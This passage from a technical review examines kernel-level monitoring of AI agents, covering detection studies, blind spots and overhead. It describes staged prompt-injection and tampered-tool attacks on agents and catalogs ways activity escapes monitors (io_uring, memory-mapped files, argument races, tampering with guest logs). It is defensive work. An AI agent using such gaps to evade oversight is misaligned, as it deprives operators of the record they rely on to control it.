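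In the last step, AgentSight gives the combined trace to a second language model and instructs it to act as a security analyst. The model returns a written assessment and a confidence score. This can catch problems that no fixed rule anticipates. However, the trace may include the attacker's text, so a hidden instruction that misled the first model could also mislead the second.

### How well Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight

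In the hidden-instruction test described earlier, the second model gave the merged trace a high attack score, citing a mismatch between the agent's actions and its stated task. Merging events makes a trace easier to read but doesn't show that it is accurate.

This was a single staged attack with an obvious mismatch between task and action, and one success is compatible with almost any detection rate. Zheng and colleagues also didn't report how the second model scored harmless sessions, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. A model that labelled every session an attack would have passed this test. Their other two cases, an agent stuck in a loop and a group of six agents competing for locked files, suggest that the tool is useful for debugging, but they don't establish either rate.

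The performance test has similar limits. Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code on three programming tasks, three times each with AgentSight and three times without:

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

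The paper's claim of "less than 3%" overhead is based on the average of these three figures, 2.9%, but two of the three tasks exceeded 3%. The code-writing overhead was 1.1 seconds, and a remote model's response time can easily vary by that much between runs. With only three runs and no reported spread, the results rule out a large slowdown but can't support a precise limit. The current documentation describes the result as CPU overhead, but the table reports elapsed time.

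### Can kernel events show what the user intended?

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) proposes a specification for systems that check agents' actions before they happen. Errico argues that kernel events alone can't show whether an action fits the user's intent, because the kernel handles calls such as `connect` and `write`, while the action being judged is usually something like "send an email" or "query the database". The kernel also has no access to the user's original request.

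The AARM specification separates actions that are always forbidden from those that depend on context. A kernel monitor can handle the first group well, for example by blocking a known malicious address. But deleting database records is correct if the user asked the agent to "clean up my test data" and alarming if the user asked for a sales report, and the system calls could be identical. AARM therefore doesn't allow products that rely only on kernel monitoring to claim compliance. It recommends eBPF as a backstop behind a system that can read the request, because the kernel is much harder for an agent to bypass.

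This argument is convincing about intent. If report.py connects to 203.0.113.7 to fetch an exchange rate, no system call shows whether ana wanted current rates in her summary. But Errico slightly understates the context available to a kernel monitor by rating it "none". eBPF programs can store information about earlier events, and Agent-Warden and ActPlane both use this to link a process that wrote a file to another that later read it. A monitor can therefore detect that an agent read a customer file and then contacted an outside address.

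Many instructions are also more concrete than Errico's examples. Zheng, Wu and colleagues found 1,361 rules, such as "never push to main directly", in the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in 64 popular software projects. They judged that 29% could be checked against a single operating-system event and another 16% against a sequence of events. The rest depended on file contents or covered matters such as how the agent should explain itself. Even the checkable rules often need translation first; "run the full test suite", for example, doesn't specify a command. In ActPlane, an agent that has read the repository does this translation.

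A kernel record can often establish whether an agent followed a specific rule, provided someone has translated the rule into file names and commands. For a broad request such as "find and fix the login bug", someone has to read the request alongside the events and judge whether they fit. AgentSight captures the prompt for that judgement, but this doesn't establish what the user meant by it.

### Measured detection and false alarms

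King and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements so far. They recorded 4,047 sessions of Claude Code, some harmless and some with staged attacks, such as tampered tools or instructions hidden in files. For each session, they kept the system calls from `strace`, the agent's transcript and the descriptions of its tools. They trained several detectors on the kernel evidence, the application evidence or both.

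The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless session. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. On attack families absent from its training data, XGBoost, a detector that combines many small decision trees, scored 0.750 with kernel evidence, 0.703 with application evidence and 0.850 with both. Combining the evidence gave the best result for seven of the ten detectors on unfamiliar attacks and for all ten on familiar ones.

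Kernel and application evidence reveal different attacks. When a tampered tool copied credentials into a log, the average score on familiar attacks was 0.976 from kernel evidence and 0.586 from application evidence, because the theft never appeared in the transcript. When a retrieved document led the agent to include a false reference in its answer, the scores were 0.703 from kernel evidence and 0.906 from application evidence. That attack changed only text and left no distinctive system calls. These results support Errico's recommendation to use both kinds of evidence.

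An operator can't tell from an AUROC how many alarms to expect. King and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model trained on kernel evidence alone, caught 98.1% of the attacks that used tampered tools and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the other sessions. The attacks were of types the model had seen in training.

The same study found that Falco's default rules flagged every attack but also every harmless session, because Claude Code routinely starts shells, reads system account files and writes hidden temporary files. King and colleagues applied their own version of the rules to `strace` output, so a real Falco installation might behave somewhat differently. Still, rules written for servers need changes before anyone uses them on agents.

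The trained detectors would probably do worse in practice, for several reasons. King and colleagues counted a session as an attack only if its effect appeared in the recorded evidence. They left out 396 sessions in which the agent used the poisoned material but the expected effect didn't appear, although adding most of them back changed the scores only slightly. The Llama model also read file paths and network addresses, so it may have learned to recognise the limited set of fake credentials and reserved addresses used in the staged attacks. Its scores fell when King and colleagues removed the names and addresses, though it could still distinguish attacks from harmless sessions.

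Detectors can also learn patterns specific to one harness. When King and colleagues tried a different agent, one detector's score dropped to 0.662, mainly because it relied on the number of files in `/tmp`. Claude Code always writes files there, but the new harness often wrote none.

Other studies of agent traces report higher false-alarm rates, though their data differ too much for a direct comparison. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a language model that judged an agent's actions one at a time detected 81.5% of unsafe traces and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe ones. When tuned rules first selected which actions to check, false alarms fell to 5.9%, but detection also fell to 72.8%. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, cites a detector that was trained on synthetic application traces and wrongly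 flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

Even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false when attacks are rare. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a week and 10 of them are attacks. Going by its figures, the Llama model would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 260 harmless sessions, so about 26 of every 27 alarms would be false. A person could review 270 sessions in a week, especially with the prompt and the kernel events side by side, but automatically stopping every flagged agent would mostly interrupt legitimate work.

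## What does the record miss?

Some of what an AI workload does never produces an event for a detector to analyze. The work may not involve the kernel, or it may reach the kernel by a route that isn't monitored. Other actions produce events whose details differ from what the kernel did. Events that a collector drops under load are a separate problem, as are intruders who control the kernel.

### Work that stays in memory

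Once report.py has read data.csv, it can sort the rows, combine them with other data and compress the result without making a system call. Houssel and colleagues point out that an attack can also be invisible at this stage, for example when it only corrupts a program's memory, but the attacker's next actions rarely go unseen. Similarly, the kernel's record can't show that an agent's script worked out everyone's salary, but the script has to make a system call to save or send the answer.

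The gap is wider when a harness keeps one Python interpreter running, as a notebook does, and passes it code piece by piece. The kernel then records a single `execve` for the whole session. File opens and connections still appear, but nothing marks where one piece of code ended and the next began. The simplest fix is for the harness to save each piece of code with the time it ran. Python also has audit hooks, which run inside the interpreter and report events such as code compilation, but they are less trustworthy than a kernel record because they share a process with the code they monitor.

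### Files mapped into memory

A program can use a file without calling `read` or `write`. It opens the file and calls `mmap`, which maps the contents into the program's own memory. When the program first touches a page of that memory (usually 4,096 bytes), the processor interrupts it and the kernel supplies the page. Later accesses to the page are ordinary memory operations. If the program changes a page of a shared mapping, the kernel writes the page back to disk later.

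Memory-mapping files is common in AI work. llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, maps model weights into memory by default. A record of its startup contains an `openat` and an `mmap` for the weights file but few `read` calls, although the program goes on to use many gigabytes of the file. A monitor that only adds up the byte counts returned by `read` would greatly underestimate how much data the program took from it. Cui and colleagues list memory-mapped access among the things Agent-Warden can't detect, so its marks don't spread through a mapping.

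The remedy is to record the mapping. The LSM hook for `mmap` receives the open file and the access the program requests, which shows what the program could do with the file but not what it did. However, the kernel allows a program to change a file through a shared mapping only if the program opened the file for both reading and writing, so a monitor can treat every writable shared mapping as a possible write. If the operator needs to know whether the contents changed, they can compare hashes of the file from before and after the run. A monitor can also trace page faults, but this produces many events and at best shows which pages the program touched, not how often.

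Auditd's file watches are less affected because they depend on the flags passed to the open call (see *auditctl(8)*). The watch on ana's credentials file would record the open whether the program then read the file or mapped it into memory.

A few other calls, including `sendfile`, `splice` and `copy_file_range`, copy data without a matching `read` and `write`. Recent versions of `cp` use `copy_file_range`. A monitor can hook these calls like any other, but its author has to include them.

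### io_uring

io_uring, which databases and storage programs use for speed, takes the requests themselves out of the system-call path. Chowdhury (2026), in *uringscope*, describes two queues in memory that a program shares with the kernel. The program writes its requests into one, such as "read 4,096 bytes from descriptor 3", and the kernel puts the results into the other. One call to `io_uring_enter` can submit a whole batch. There is also a mode in which a kernel thread keeps checking the queue and the program doesn't need to make a call at all. In Chowdhury's test of this mode, a program carried out 1.46 million operations a second without a single `io_uring_enter`.

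The tracepoints for `openat` and `connect` don't fire for these requests, so the earlier bpftrace script would miss them. `strace` shows the program setting up the queues but not the requests it puts in them. A developer raised this on the `strace` mailing list in 2020, and Chowdhury found no later fix.

The kernel has about eighteen tracepoints for io_uring activity, but kernel developers don't promise to keep them stable. Between Linux 5.15 and 6.17, they renamed the tracepoint for submitting a request and changed the arguments of the one for completing it. An earlier tool, uring-trace, works only on kernels 6.1 to 6.7. Chowdhury's tool, uringscope, contains several versions of the affected eBPF programs and loads the right one when it starts. When Linux 6.17 changed the completion tracepoint again, he had to add about 40 lines of code.

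Even with the right tracepoint, a monitor can attribute a request to the wrong thread. The kernel may handle the request on a helper thread whose short name begins with `iou-sqp-` or `iou-wrk-`, and a filter for "python3" would then discard it. Chowdhury's tool instead records which process created each pair of queues and attributes that pair's requests to that process.

uringscope is a performance tool, and the record it keeps of each request contains the type of operation and its timing, not a file name. For security monitoring, LSM hooks are probably better. The kernel runs its usual permission checks on an open or a connection whether the request came from a system call or from io_uring, so an eBPF program on those hooks sees both. Phoronix's *SELinux/LSM/Smack Controls + Auditing For IO_uring Comes With Linux 5.16* quotes the developers' summary of what was still missing. They added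 LSM hooks for io_uring's more unusual features, such as running a request with different credentials. Not every hook inside the kernel has this advantage. Cui and colleagues list io_uring as another blind spot of Agent-Warden, even though its programs also run in the kernel.

Linux 5.16 also added io_uring auditing, which deliberately covers only some operations for performance reasons. Debian's *uringop_table.h*, which lists the operations that audit rules can name, includes `openat`, `connect`, `sendmsg`, `renameat` and `unlinkat`. It has no entries for ordinary reads and writes, which matches the way auditd treats system calls. In June 2026, Robaina (2026) proposed that the audit system skip a new kind of receive operation, and the audit maintainer, Paul Moore, agreed. Moore added that connections and writes on unconnected sockets are of interest.

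These records are also less complete than those for system calls. The example in Moore's patch, *audit,io_uring,io-wq*, includes the operation number, process IDs and user IDs, but no `auid` or session number. If ana's agent ran a program through `sudo` and that program used io_uring, the record would contain user 0 and no mention of ana. An investigator would have to get her login identifier from the `execve` record with the same process ID.

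Seccomp is the weakest of the three for io_uring, because its filters see only a system call's arguments and the requests are in the queue. As io_uring's creator, Axboe (2026), explains in *[GIT PULL] io_uring cBPF filter support*, container software that needs filtering has had to refuse `io_uring_setup` and with it all of io_uring. His 2026 patches add filters for individual operations, which can check, for example, the address type of a new socket or certain flags of an open. The kernel runs a filter after copying the request's data into its own memory, and child processes inherit the filter. These filters can help an operator restrict an agent, but they can't record what it does because they only permit or deny operations and don't log anything.

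On a machine that runs agents, the simplest option is usually to turn io_uring off with the kernel setting `kernel.io_uring_disabled`. Python's standard library doesn't use io_uring, and most agent commands work without it. According to Rizzo's documentation, a value of 1 limits io_uring to privileged processes and members of one chosen group, and 2 prevents all processes from creating new queues. Programs that already have queues can keep using them, so the setting belongs in the boot configuration.

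Docker's default seccomp profile blocks io_uring, but Kubernetes applies no seccomp profile unless the operator asks for one. Chowdhury notes that Google disabled io_uring across its servers because of the security risk. If a database on the same machine needs io_uring, an audit rule on `io_uring_setup` will at least record which other programs start using it.

### Arguments that change after the monitor reads them

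An eBPF program at the start of `openat` reads the file name from the calling process's memory. The kernel then makes its own copy of the name and uses that to find the file. If another thread changes the name between the two reads, the record contains one name and the kernel opens a different file. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use race, which also affects seccomp supervisors. Reading the name at the end of the call, as the bpftrace script does, doesn't prevent the race.

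The problem affects system calls that take a pointer into the program's memory, which Houssel and colleagues (2026) count as 282 of 407. The proportion is slightly higher among the calls in security tools' attack signatures, at 30 of 41 for Falco and 14 of 19 for Tracee. The serious cases are calls that point to a file name or a network address, because a wrong value there changes what the record appears to show.

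Houssel and colleagues warn that the time between the two reads isn't always short, so an investigator shouldn't rely on entry arguments alone if the program may have been hostile.

File names can also be missing from the record without any attempt to evade monitoring. If the page that contains the name isn't in memory yet, an ordinary eBPF program can't wait for the kernel to fetch it, so the name is recorded as blank. The kernel has normally fetched the page by the end of the call, which is a good reason to read names then, despite the race.

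LSM hooks avoid both problems. By the time the kernel calls its security modules, it has copied the name or address into its own memory, where the monitored program can't alter it. A kprobe or fentry program can get the same protection by attaching to the functions that call the security modules rather than to the system calls. Auditd's file names and socket addresses also come from the kernel's copies.

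A monitor that uses both LSM and system-call hooks can join their events by thread. It should take the file's identity from the LSM event and the result from the end of the system call. Simply comparing the file names in the two events would raise false alarms, because relative paths and symbolic links make the names differ even when nothing is wrong.

### Do LSM hooks cover every flow of data?

Nobody has shown that Linux Security Module (LSM) hooks catch every movement of data. Linux 6.14 has 265 of these hooks, designed to control access rather than track data. Houssel and colleagues cite work by Laurent Georget and others, who used the compiler's map of the kernel's code to check which system-call paths reach an LSM hook. On Linux 4.3, they found hooks missing for pipes, `splice`, repeated messages on a socket, unmapping memory and detaching shared memory.

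The analysis is about a decade old and predates io_uring, and kernel developers have since added some of the missing hooks. CamFlow, another research system, needed a modified kernel with extra hooks to cover all flows between kernel objects, and only some of those hooks are in the standard kernel today. The system-call monitors that Houssel and colleagues surveyed watch very different sets of calls, and none of their developers checked whether the chosen set was enough.

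The missing hooks mostly concern data moving between things that a process already has open. An operator who wants to know which programs an agent ran, which files it opened and which addresses it contacted can rely on hooks that have existed for many years. The gaps matter more for a system that tries to trace a secret from process to process, as ActPlane does, because one missing hook can make it lose track of the secret. It would be worth repeating Georget's analysis on a current kernel before relying on such a trace as evidence that data did not leak.

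### Encrypted traffic

A monitor in the kernel can record an encrypted connection's destination, timing and number of bytes, but not its content. The destination address may not identify the website, because many unrelated sites share the addresses of a large hosting company. If the monitor also records DNS traffic, the name lookup just before the connection often narrows down which site it was.

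A defender can read the content of encrypted traffic before encryption with a uprobe, as AgentSight does, or route the agent's traffic through a proxy. The proxy decrypts each connection, logs it and encrypts it again, so the agent's programs must trust a certificate that the operator issues. Unlike hooks on a particular library, this works for any programming language, but programs that accept only their own provider's certificate won't connect through the proxy. The operator can then decide whether to exempt that provider. Encryption can also hide the contents of files. If an agent's script encrypts an archive before saving it, the kernel record shows the archive's name and size, but the key needed to read it may never leave memory.

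### Local sockets and shared memory

When an agent hands work to a local service through a Unix socket, the socket's path, such as /run/docker.sock, identifies the service but not the request. Agent-Warden's marks don't carry across pipes, Unix sockets or shared memory, which Cui and colleagues leave to future work.

A process can send an open file descriptor to another process over a Unix socket, and the receiver can then read the file without opening it. A monitor that rebuilds each process's descriptor table from its `openat` calls would be unable to match the received descriptor to a file, but one that looks up the descriptor in the kernel would still find the right file. The kernel also has an LSM hook that runs when a process receives a descriptor.

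Once two processes have mapped the same region of shared memory, they can exchange data with ordinary memory operations, so the only events to record are those that set up and remove the mapping. A monitor can record that the processes could communicate, but not how much data they exchanged or what it contained.

In most cases it is more useful to limit which sockets an agent can reach than to decode what it sends.

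### Activity before the monitor attached

A monitor that starts after the workload misses the calls that opened its existing files and connections. If the harness connected to its model provider an hour earlier, the monitor may record thousands of sends on descriptor 7 without the `connect` call that would identify their destination. The gap is larger for files already mapped into memory, which may produce no further events at all.

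The monitor can recover part of this from `/proc`, which lists the open descriptors and mapped files of each running process. eBPF also has iterators, programs that walk through the kernel's lists of processes and open files and report each entry. Both methods show only the state at the moment they run, so they miss files that the agent opened and closed earlier and processes that have exited.

When Chowdhury's tool attaches to a running program, it looks up the existing io_uring queues in `/proc` and reports any completed request whose start it didn't see as "untracked". A recording can also end before some requests complete. In his heaviest test, the tool counted 36,838,423 requests and 36,838,148 completions, and the remaining 275 were still in progress when it detached. Other monitors would benefit from a similar count, which would let an investigator distinguish a late start from a fault.

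The better remedy is to start recording before any agent starts. The service manager can start the collector first, or the launcher can wait until the collector reports that its hooks are active. For auditd, the boot parameter `audit=1` makes the kernel prepare processes for auditing even if they start before the daemon. Seccomp has no such gap when a harness launches a command with the filter already installed.

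### GPUs

Model servers and training jobs make system calls to set up their work on a GPU, but the arithmetic itself runs without them. On a machine with NVIDIA hardware, the process opens device files such as /dev/nvidia0 and sends commands to the driver with `ioctl`, a general-purpose system call for controlling devices. Each `ioctl` carries a command number and a pointer to a driver-specific structure. The process uses these calls to get GPU memory and a command queue mapped into its own memory. It can then start computations by writing to the queue, without a system call for each one.

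The host can therefore record which process used the GPU and for how long. If its tools can decode the driver's structures, it may also record how much memory the process requested. These events don't show whether the GPU was training a model or answering users' questions.

Alex Zenla, the technology chief of the security company Edera, which sells an isolation layer for GPU workloads, told LinuxInsider that GPUs bypass the operating system's usual protections, including eBPF visibility. This is accurate for the computation itself, but the claim is a little too broad because the setup calls do go through the kernel.

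Defenders can get more detail in user space. Programs normally start GPU work through a library such as NVIDIA's CUDA, and uprobes on the library's functions can record each launch and each copy between main memory and the GPU. As with TLS, the monitor has to find the functions first, and a program that contains its own copy of the library may need special handling. The driver's utilisation and memory counters are less detailed but don't depend on the program.

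Some developers are also extending eBPF to the GPU. The open-source project bpftime, for instance, can translate an eBPF program into GPU code and insert it into the functions that a workload runs there. This can show how long a GPU function takes or which memory it uses. But it is mainly a tool for performance work, and it is hard to infer a model's purpose from a list of matrix multiplications. The datasets, code and configuration files that a training job opens are likely to be more informative than anything on the GPU, and the kernel can already record those file opens.

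### RDMA between machines

Large training jobs exchange data through remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which the network card moves data between the memories of two machines without involving either kernel in each transfer. A process first opens a device under /dev/infiniband, registers the memory that the card may use, and sets up its queues. It then requests transfers by writing to memory it shares with the card, without calling `send`. The packets bypass the kernel's network code, including any eBPF programs and firewalls there. Some transfers require no action from the program on the receiving machine. The card can also move data directly to and from GPU memory.

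The host record usually includes the setup, because the machines often find each other over ordinary TCP connections first. The `connect` events at the start of a job may therefore show which machines took part. An operator can get the volume of data from counters on the network card or the switches. These counters give totals for a port, so if several jobs share the card, the operator can't divide the totals by process and needs the job scheduler's log to see which jobs were running.

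An agent that writes reports doesn't need GPU or RDMA devices. If its container doesn't include their device files, both gaps disappear for that agent, and an attempt to open one of the files becomes a useful event to record.

### gVisor and virtual machines

Everything so far applies only when the agent's system calls reach the monitored kernel, and many agent sandboxes are designed to prevent that.

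gVisor, developed at Google, runs a substitute kernel as an ordinary program. When report.py in a gVisor sandbox calls `openat`, gVisor intercepts the call and handles it, and makes calls of its own to the host only when it needs something. The host's record shows gVisor's processes, not `python3`, with a limited range of calls. gVisor normally has its own network code as well and sends finished packets to the host. A host rule for `connect` therefore wouldn't match report.py's connection, though a monitor of the sandbox's network interface would still see packets for 203.0.113.7.

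The operator needs events from gVisor itself to see what the agent did. gVisor's runtime monitoring feature can report system calls and process starts inside the sandbox to a collector outside it. The collector then depends on gVisor for its evidence, as other monitors depend on Linux.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, which handles all of the agent's system calls. On the host, the machine appears as a single long-running process that reads and writes a disk image. The host can measure the machine's network traffic and compare the disk image before and after the agent runs, but recording individual commands requires a monitor inside the guest. Docker on a Mac also runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine, so a monitor for those containers has to run there too, and it won't record anything the agent does directly on macOS.

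Zenla argues for giving each workload its own kernel, because containers share one and a serious bug in it can undermine them all, along with defences such as eBPF and seccomp. That is a reasonable argument for isolation, but separate kernels make recording more work, because each virtual machine needs its own monitor, whereas one monitor can cover all the containers on a host. Each guest should send its events out as they occur, since a disposable machine's local log is lost when the machine is. If the agent has administrator rights inside the guest, as it often does in a sandbox, it can also tamper with the guest's record. Network records from the host are a useful check because the agent can't edit them.

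### Remote tools

When an agent uses a tool on another machine, the local kernel handles only the network traffic between them. Suppose Ana asks her agent to clear old entries from a customer database that another company hosts. The record shows a connection and a few kilobytes in each direction. The deletion happens on the other company's servers, and the record would look much the same if the agent had only counted the entries.

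A request may not open a new connection, because programs often keep one open and send many requests over it. A gateway may also offer dozens of tools at a single address. Some model providers run tools such as web search on their own servers. In that case the agent's machine only exchanges messages with the model, and the local record doesn't include the web pages the tool visited.

A defender has to combine the remote service's audit log, which shows the action, with the harness log, which shows the request. The two are much easier to match if each agent has its own account with the service, because a shared key makes all agents look alike in the service's log. It also helps if the harness attaches an identifier to each request and the service stores it. If the service keeps no usable log, the operator can send the agent's tool calls through a gateway that records them before passing them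 on. The gateway captures what the agent asked for and what the service answered, but the operator still has to trust that the service did what its answer says.

### Visibility and remedies by activity

The seccomp column describes the `LOG` result unless the entry mentions a supervisor. The eBPF column describes a monitor running on the kernel that handles the agent's calls, except in the rows for gVisor and virtual machines.

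| Activity | eBPF | auditd | seccomp | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation in memory | None, except through hooks in the program | None | None | Save the code that the harness runs |
| Access to a mapped file | The open and the mapping | The open, and the mapping if a rule covers it | The calls, without file names | Treat a writable shared mapping as a possible write; compare hashes |
| io_uring requests | LSM hooks for opens and connections; io_uring tracepoints | Selected operations since Linux 5.16, without `auid` | Only the io_uring calls themselves | Disable io_uring where possible |
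| Arguments in program memory | Open to the race at system calls; reliable at LSM hooks | Names and addresses from the kernel's copy | `LOG` omits them; a supervisor is open to the race | Take file names and addresses from LSM hooks |
| Encrypted content | Ciphertext, or plain text through a uprobe | Destination only | The call only | Proxy, or hooks on the TLS library |
| Request to a local service | Socket path and byte counts | Socket path | The call only | Use the service's log; restrict access to sockets |
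| Activity before attachment | Current state through iterators | None | None | Start recording before the agent |
| GPU computation | Device setup; launches through uprobes on the GPU library | Device opens, and `ioctl` if a rule covers it | The calls, without device names | GPU counters; withhold the device from agents |
| RDMA transfers | Setup only | Setup only | Setup calls only | Card and switch counters; scheduler log |
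| Commands inside gVisor | gVisor's own calls and network packets | gVisor's own calls | gVisor's own calls | gVisor's runtime monitoring |
| Commands inside a virtual machine | On the host, only the machine's process and its traffic | On the host, only the machine's process | On the host, only the machine's process | Run a monitor in the guest and send its events out |
| Action by a remote tool | Connection and byte counts | Connection, if it is new | The call only | Remote audit log with one account per agent; gateway |

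## How much does recording slow the workload?

Recording takes processor time equal to the time per event multiplied by the number of events. If a monitor spends 1 microsecond on each event and the machine produces 100,000 events a second, recording takes 0.1 seconds of processor time every second. That is 10% of one core, or about 0.4% of a 24-core machine's total capacity.

While an eBPF program runs, the process that made the call has to wait. The collector can run on another core, so it slows the workload only if the two compete for processors, memory or the disk.

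### What one event costs

An empty eBPF program shows the minimum time a hook adds. In a benchmark from Cloudflare's ebpf_exporter (copy hosted on GitVerse), an empty program on the trivial system call `getpid` added 15 nanoseconds with a tracepoint, 24 with fentry and 137 with a kprobe. The call alone took 117 nanoseconds, so the kprobe more than doubled its time. Real programs spend most of their time on other things, so this doubling doesn't predict how much they would slow down.

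An eBPF program takes longer to run when it does useful work. *Waiting at the front door* (Sundberg, Brunstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes netstacklat, an eBPF tool that measures how long incoming network data waits in the kernel. It adds each measurement to a running tally in kernel memory, which takes about 225 nanoseconds. Most of the other tools tested in the paper send every event to user space, and their eBPF programs typically took just over 1 microsecond. A security monitor usually has to send every event too, because a tally of file opens doesn't show which files were opened.

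Handling events in user space can slow a workload more than the eBPF programs that record them. When Sundberg and colleagues loaded a web server until it had no spare processor time, netstacklat reduced the number of requests served by less than 2%, while the other tools reduced it by 17 to 42%. One of those tools, pwru, spent only about 1.5% of the machine's processor time in its eBPF programs when it watched nearly the same functions as netstacklat, so most of its slowdown probably came from handling the events afterwards. Most of the tools slowed the server much less when it had a single connection and plenty of idle capacity.

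### The same load with different hooks

Houssel and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of hook types, on a 24-core machine with Linux 6.1. The network test made 50,000 connections to a local web server, the file test wrote 50,000 files of 512 KB, and the process test ran `echo` 50,000 times. Every eBPF program recorded the same few fields and used the same collector. The table shows the increase in processor time compared with an unmonitored run, averaged over ten runs.

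| Where the program attached | Hook | Network | Files | Processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System call, entry only | fentry | 0.76% | 8.12% | 1.15% |
| | tracepoint | 1.43% | 8.63% | 1.22% |
| | kprobe | 1.66% | 9.10% | 1.30% |
| Security check, entry only | fentry | 0.82% | 7.01% | 1.04% |
| | kprobe | 1.10% | 8.99% | 1.10% |
| Security check, entry and exit | fentry and fexit | 1.22% | 10.01% | 2.04% |
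| | kprobe and kretprobe | 1.40% | 12.99% | 2.10% |
| Security check, one attachment | LSM | 0.89% | 7.27% | 1.13% |

The slowdown depends more on the kind of work than on the choice of hook. Among the entry hooks, fentry always added the least overhead and kprobes added the most, but at the system calls they differed by at most about one percentage point. Kprobes were also slowest in the ebpf_exporter benchmark, though tracepoints were slightly faster than fentry there. Fentry and tracepoints are both reasonable choices for speed.

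Recording file creation slowed the workload several times as much as recording connections or processes. Houssel and colleagues attribute this to the heavier work of reading the arguments and to slow kernel steps, such as computing a security label for each new file. The system-call programs also had to inspect extra opens, but that explains only part of the difference, because the LSM program ran just once per new file and still added 7.27%. The slowdown is probably also larger because creating a file takes the kernel less work than starting a program, so the same delay per event is a larger percentage.

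Recording results adds overhead because the fentry and kprobe programs then need a second attachment at the function's exit, which roughly doubles their work per event. The LSM program gets the verdict with one attachment, so it has the lowest overhead of the three at the security check when the verdict is recorded.

If an operator also needs system-call hooks to record byte counts or failed attempts, those slow the workload further. Each test recorded only one kind of event, but a monitor for agents would normally watch dozens of calls, so it would slow the workload more than the tests did.

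### What early filtering saves

Houssel and colleagues measured how much filtering saves, using one traced container and one untraced copy. The figures below are for the LSM program.

| Where the filtering happened | Network | Files | Processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program ran, through the cgroup | 0.69% | 7.89% | 0.45% |
| Inside the program | 0.85% | 8.55% | 0.85% |
| Afterwards, in user space | 1.65% | 9.55% | 1.66% |

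Moving the filter from user space to the cgroup reduced the slowdown by between 1 and 1.7 percentage points in each workload. This removed almost three quarters of the slowdown in the process test, but made little difference to the file test, where most of the slowdown came from events that the monitor had to record anyway. The cgroup-attached LSM program also slowed the workloads less than an fentry program that filtered internally, which slowed them by 0.81%, 8.43% and 0.57%.

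Filtering also affects programs that nobody wants to monitor. Craun, Hussain and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating eBPF Tracing Overhead on Untraced Processes*, measured this with memcached, a server that keeps data in memory. They attached eBPF programs to two of the system calls it uses, although memcached was not their target:

| Setup | Operations per second | Decrease |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 573,939 | |
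| Program recorded every process | 515,618 | 10.2% |
| Program checked the PID and stopped | 558,364 | 2.7% |
| Modified kernel checked the PID first | 565,356 | 1.5% |

The 10.2% figure is probably too high, because the test program used a slow debugging function to write its output. The 2.7% figure isn't affected, because the program stopped before it wrote anything. Craun and colleagues also found that untraced processes slow down more as the number of hooks grows, so a monitor meant for one agent can slow a database on the same machine. Attaching an LSM program to the agent's cgroup limits the overhead for other processes to a brief check, and doesn't require a modified kernel.

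### Why published percentages are hard to compare

*eBPF-Based Cybersecurity Mechanisms* (Kostopoulos, Tsakonas and Markakis, 2026) reviews 54 studies and reports a median overhead of 2.4% of processor use, with an interval of 1.1 to 8.6%, and overhead of 10 to 20% on the busiest kernel paths. The reviewed systems include packet processors as well as monitors, so the median doesn't predict the overhead of any particular recorder.

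The same measurement can be reported as very different percentages. On an overloaded 192-core server at Cloudflare, netstacklat used about 45 milliseconds of processor time per second. Sundberg and colleagues describe this as 4.5% of one core and as about 0.035% of the server's total processor load. Only the first figure helps in deciding whether a single busy core can take the extra work.

The collector can also use a lot of processor time without making the job finish later, if the job has idle cores available. If the job spends most of its time waiting for a remote model, the wait lengthens the baseline, so any slowdown looks small as a percentage. AgentSight's average of 2.9% is similar to Agent-Warden's 0.2 to 3.5%, but AgentSight's figure came from sessions that included such waits, while Agent-Warden's came from a loop that only created processes and handled files.

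The slowdown depends as much on which events a monitor records as on how fast its code runs. A monitor that records only program starts will slow the workload less than one that also records every read and write, even if it takes longer to handle each event.

Lost events can also make a monitor's overhead look low. When the ring buffer is full, the eBPF program and the collector both have less to do, so the measured overhead falls as the record becomes less complete. For this reason, Houssel and colleagues warn against judging a tool by its overhead alone. A report of overhead should also give the event count and the share of events lost.

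### An agent that waits for its model

Most agents spend much of their time waiting for the model. This wait took about 47 to 78% of the run time across the agent frameworks tested in *AgentLens* (2026), and model inference took 71 to 98% in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026). *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured only 40 to 45% for Claude Code on programming tasks, but its run time included starting the container and the agent, which took another 31 to 48%.

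With Claude Haiku 4.5, those tasks lasted 5.8 minutes on average and used 13.2% of one core, or about 46 seconds of processor time per task. If recording added 10% to that processor time, which is more than the LSM program added in the file test, each task would need 4.6 more seconds of it. Even if all of that delayed the agent, the task would take only 1.3% longer, which a user is unlikely to notice.

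The same study suggests that a shared host usually has processor time to spare for a collector, because memory ran out first. At peak demand, 128 GB of memory was enough for 32 to 64 agents, and that many agents would use less than 36% of the 24 cores.

These averages hide short bursts, because an agent may wait for 30 seconds and then run a whole test suite. Some agents also do much more work locally. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), average processor use was 22% for coding tasks, but use reached 86% for tasks that retrieved documents from a local collection. The slowdown for such retrieval tasks should be closer to the increase in processor time.

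### A parallel build

A parallel build keeps every core busy, so there is almost no idle time in which recording could run without slowing the build. It also produces many events, because it starts several processes for each source file and opens a great many headers. Compilers look for each header in several directories, and every failed attempt is another event.

No one seems to have measured a security recorder on such a build in a controlled test, but the formula gives a rough estimate. Suppose a build compiles 3,000 files with 2,000 attempted opens each, and takes 20 minutes of processor time, or 50 seconds on 24 cores. That is 6 million attempts, or 120,000 a second. If the eBPF programs take 1 microsecond per attempt, they add 6 seconds of processor time, or 0.5%. If the collector spends another 5 microseconds on each event, it adds 30 seconds, bringing the total to 3%. The build would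 finish about 1.5 seconds later, provided the collector can keep up.

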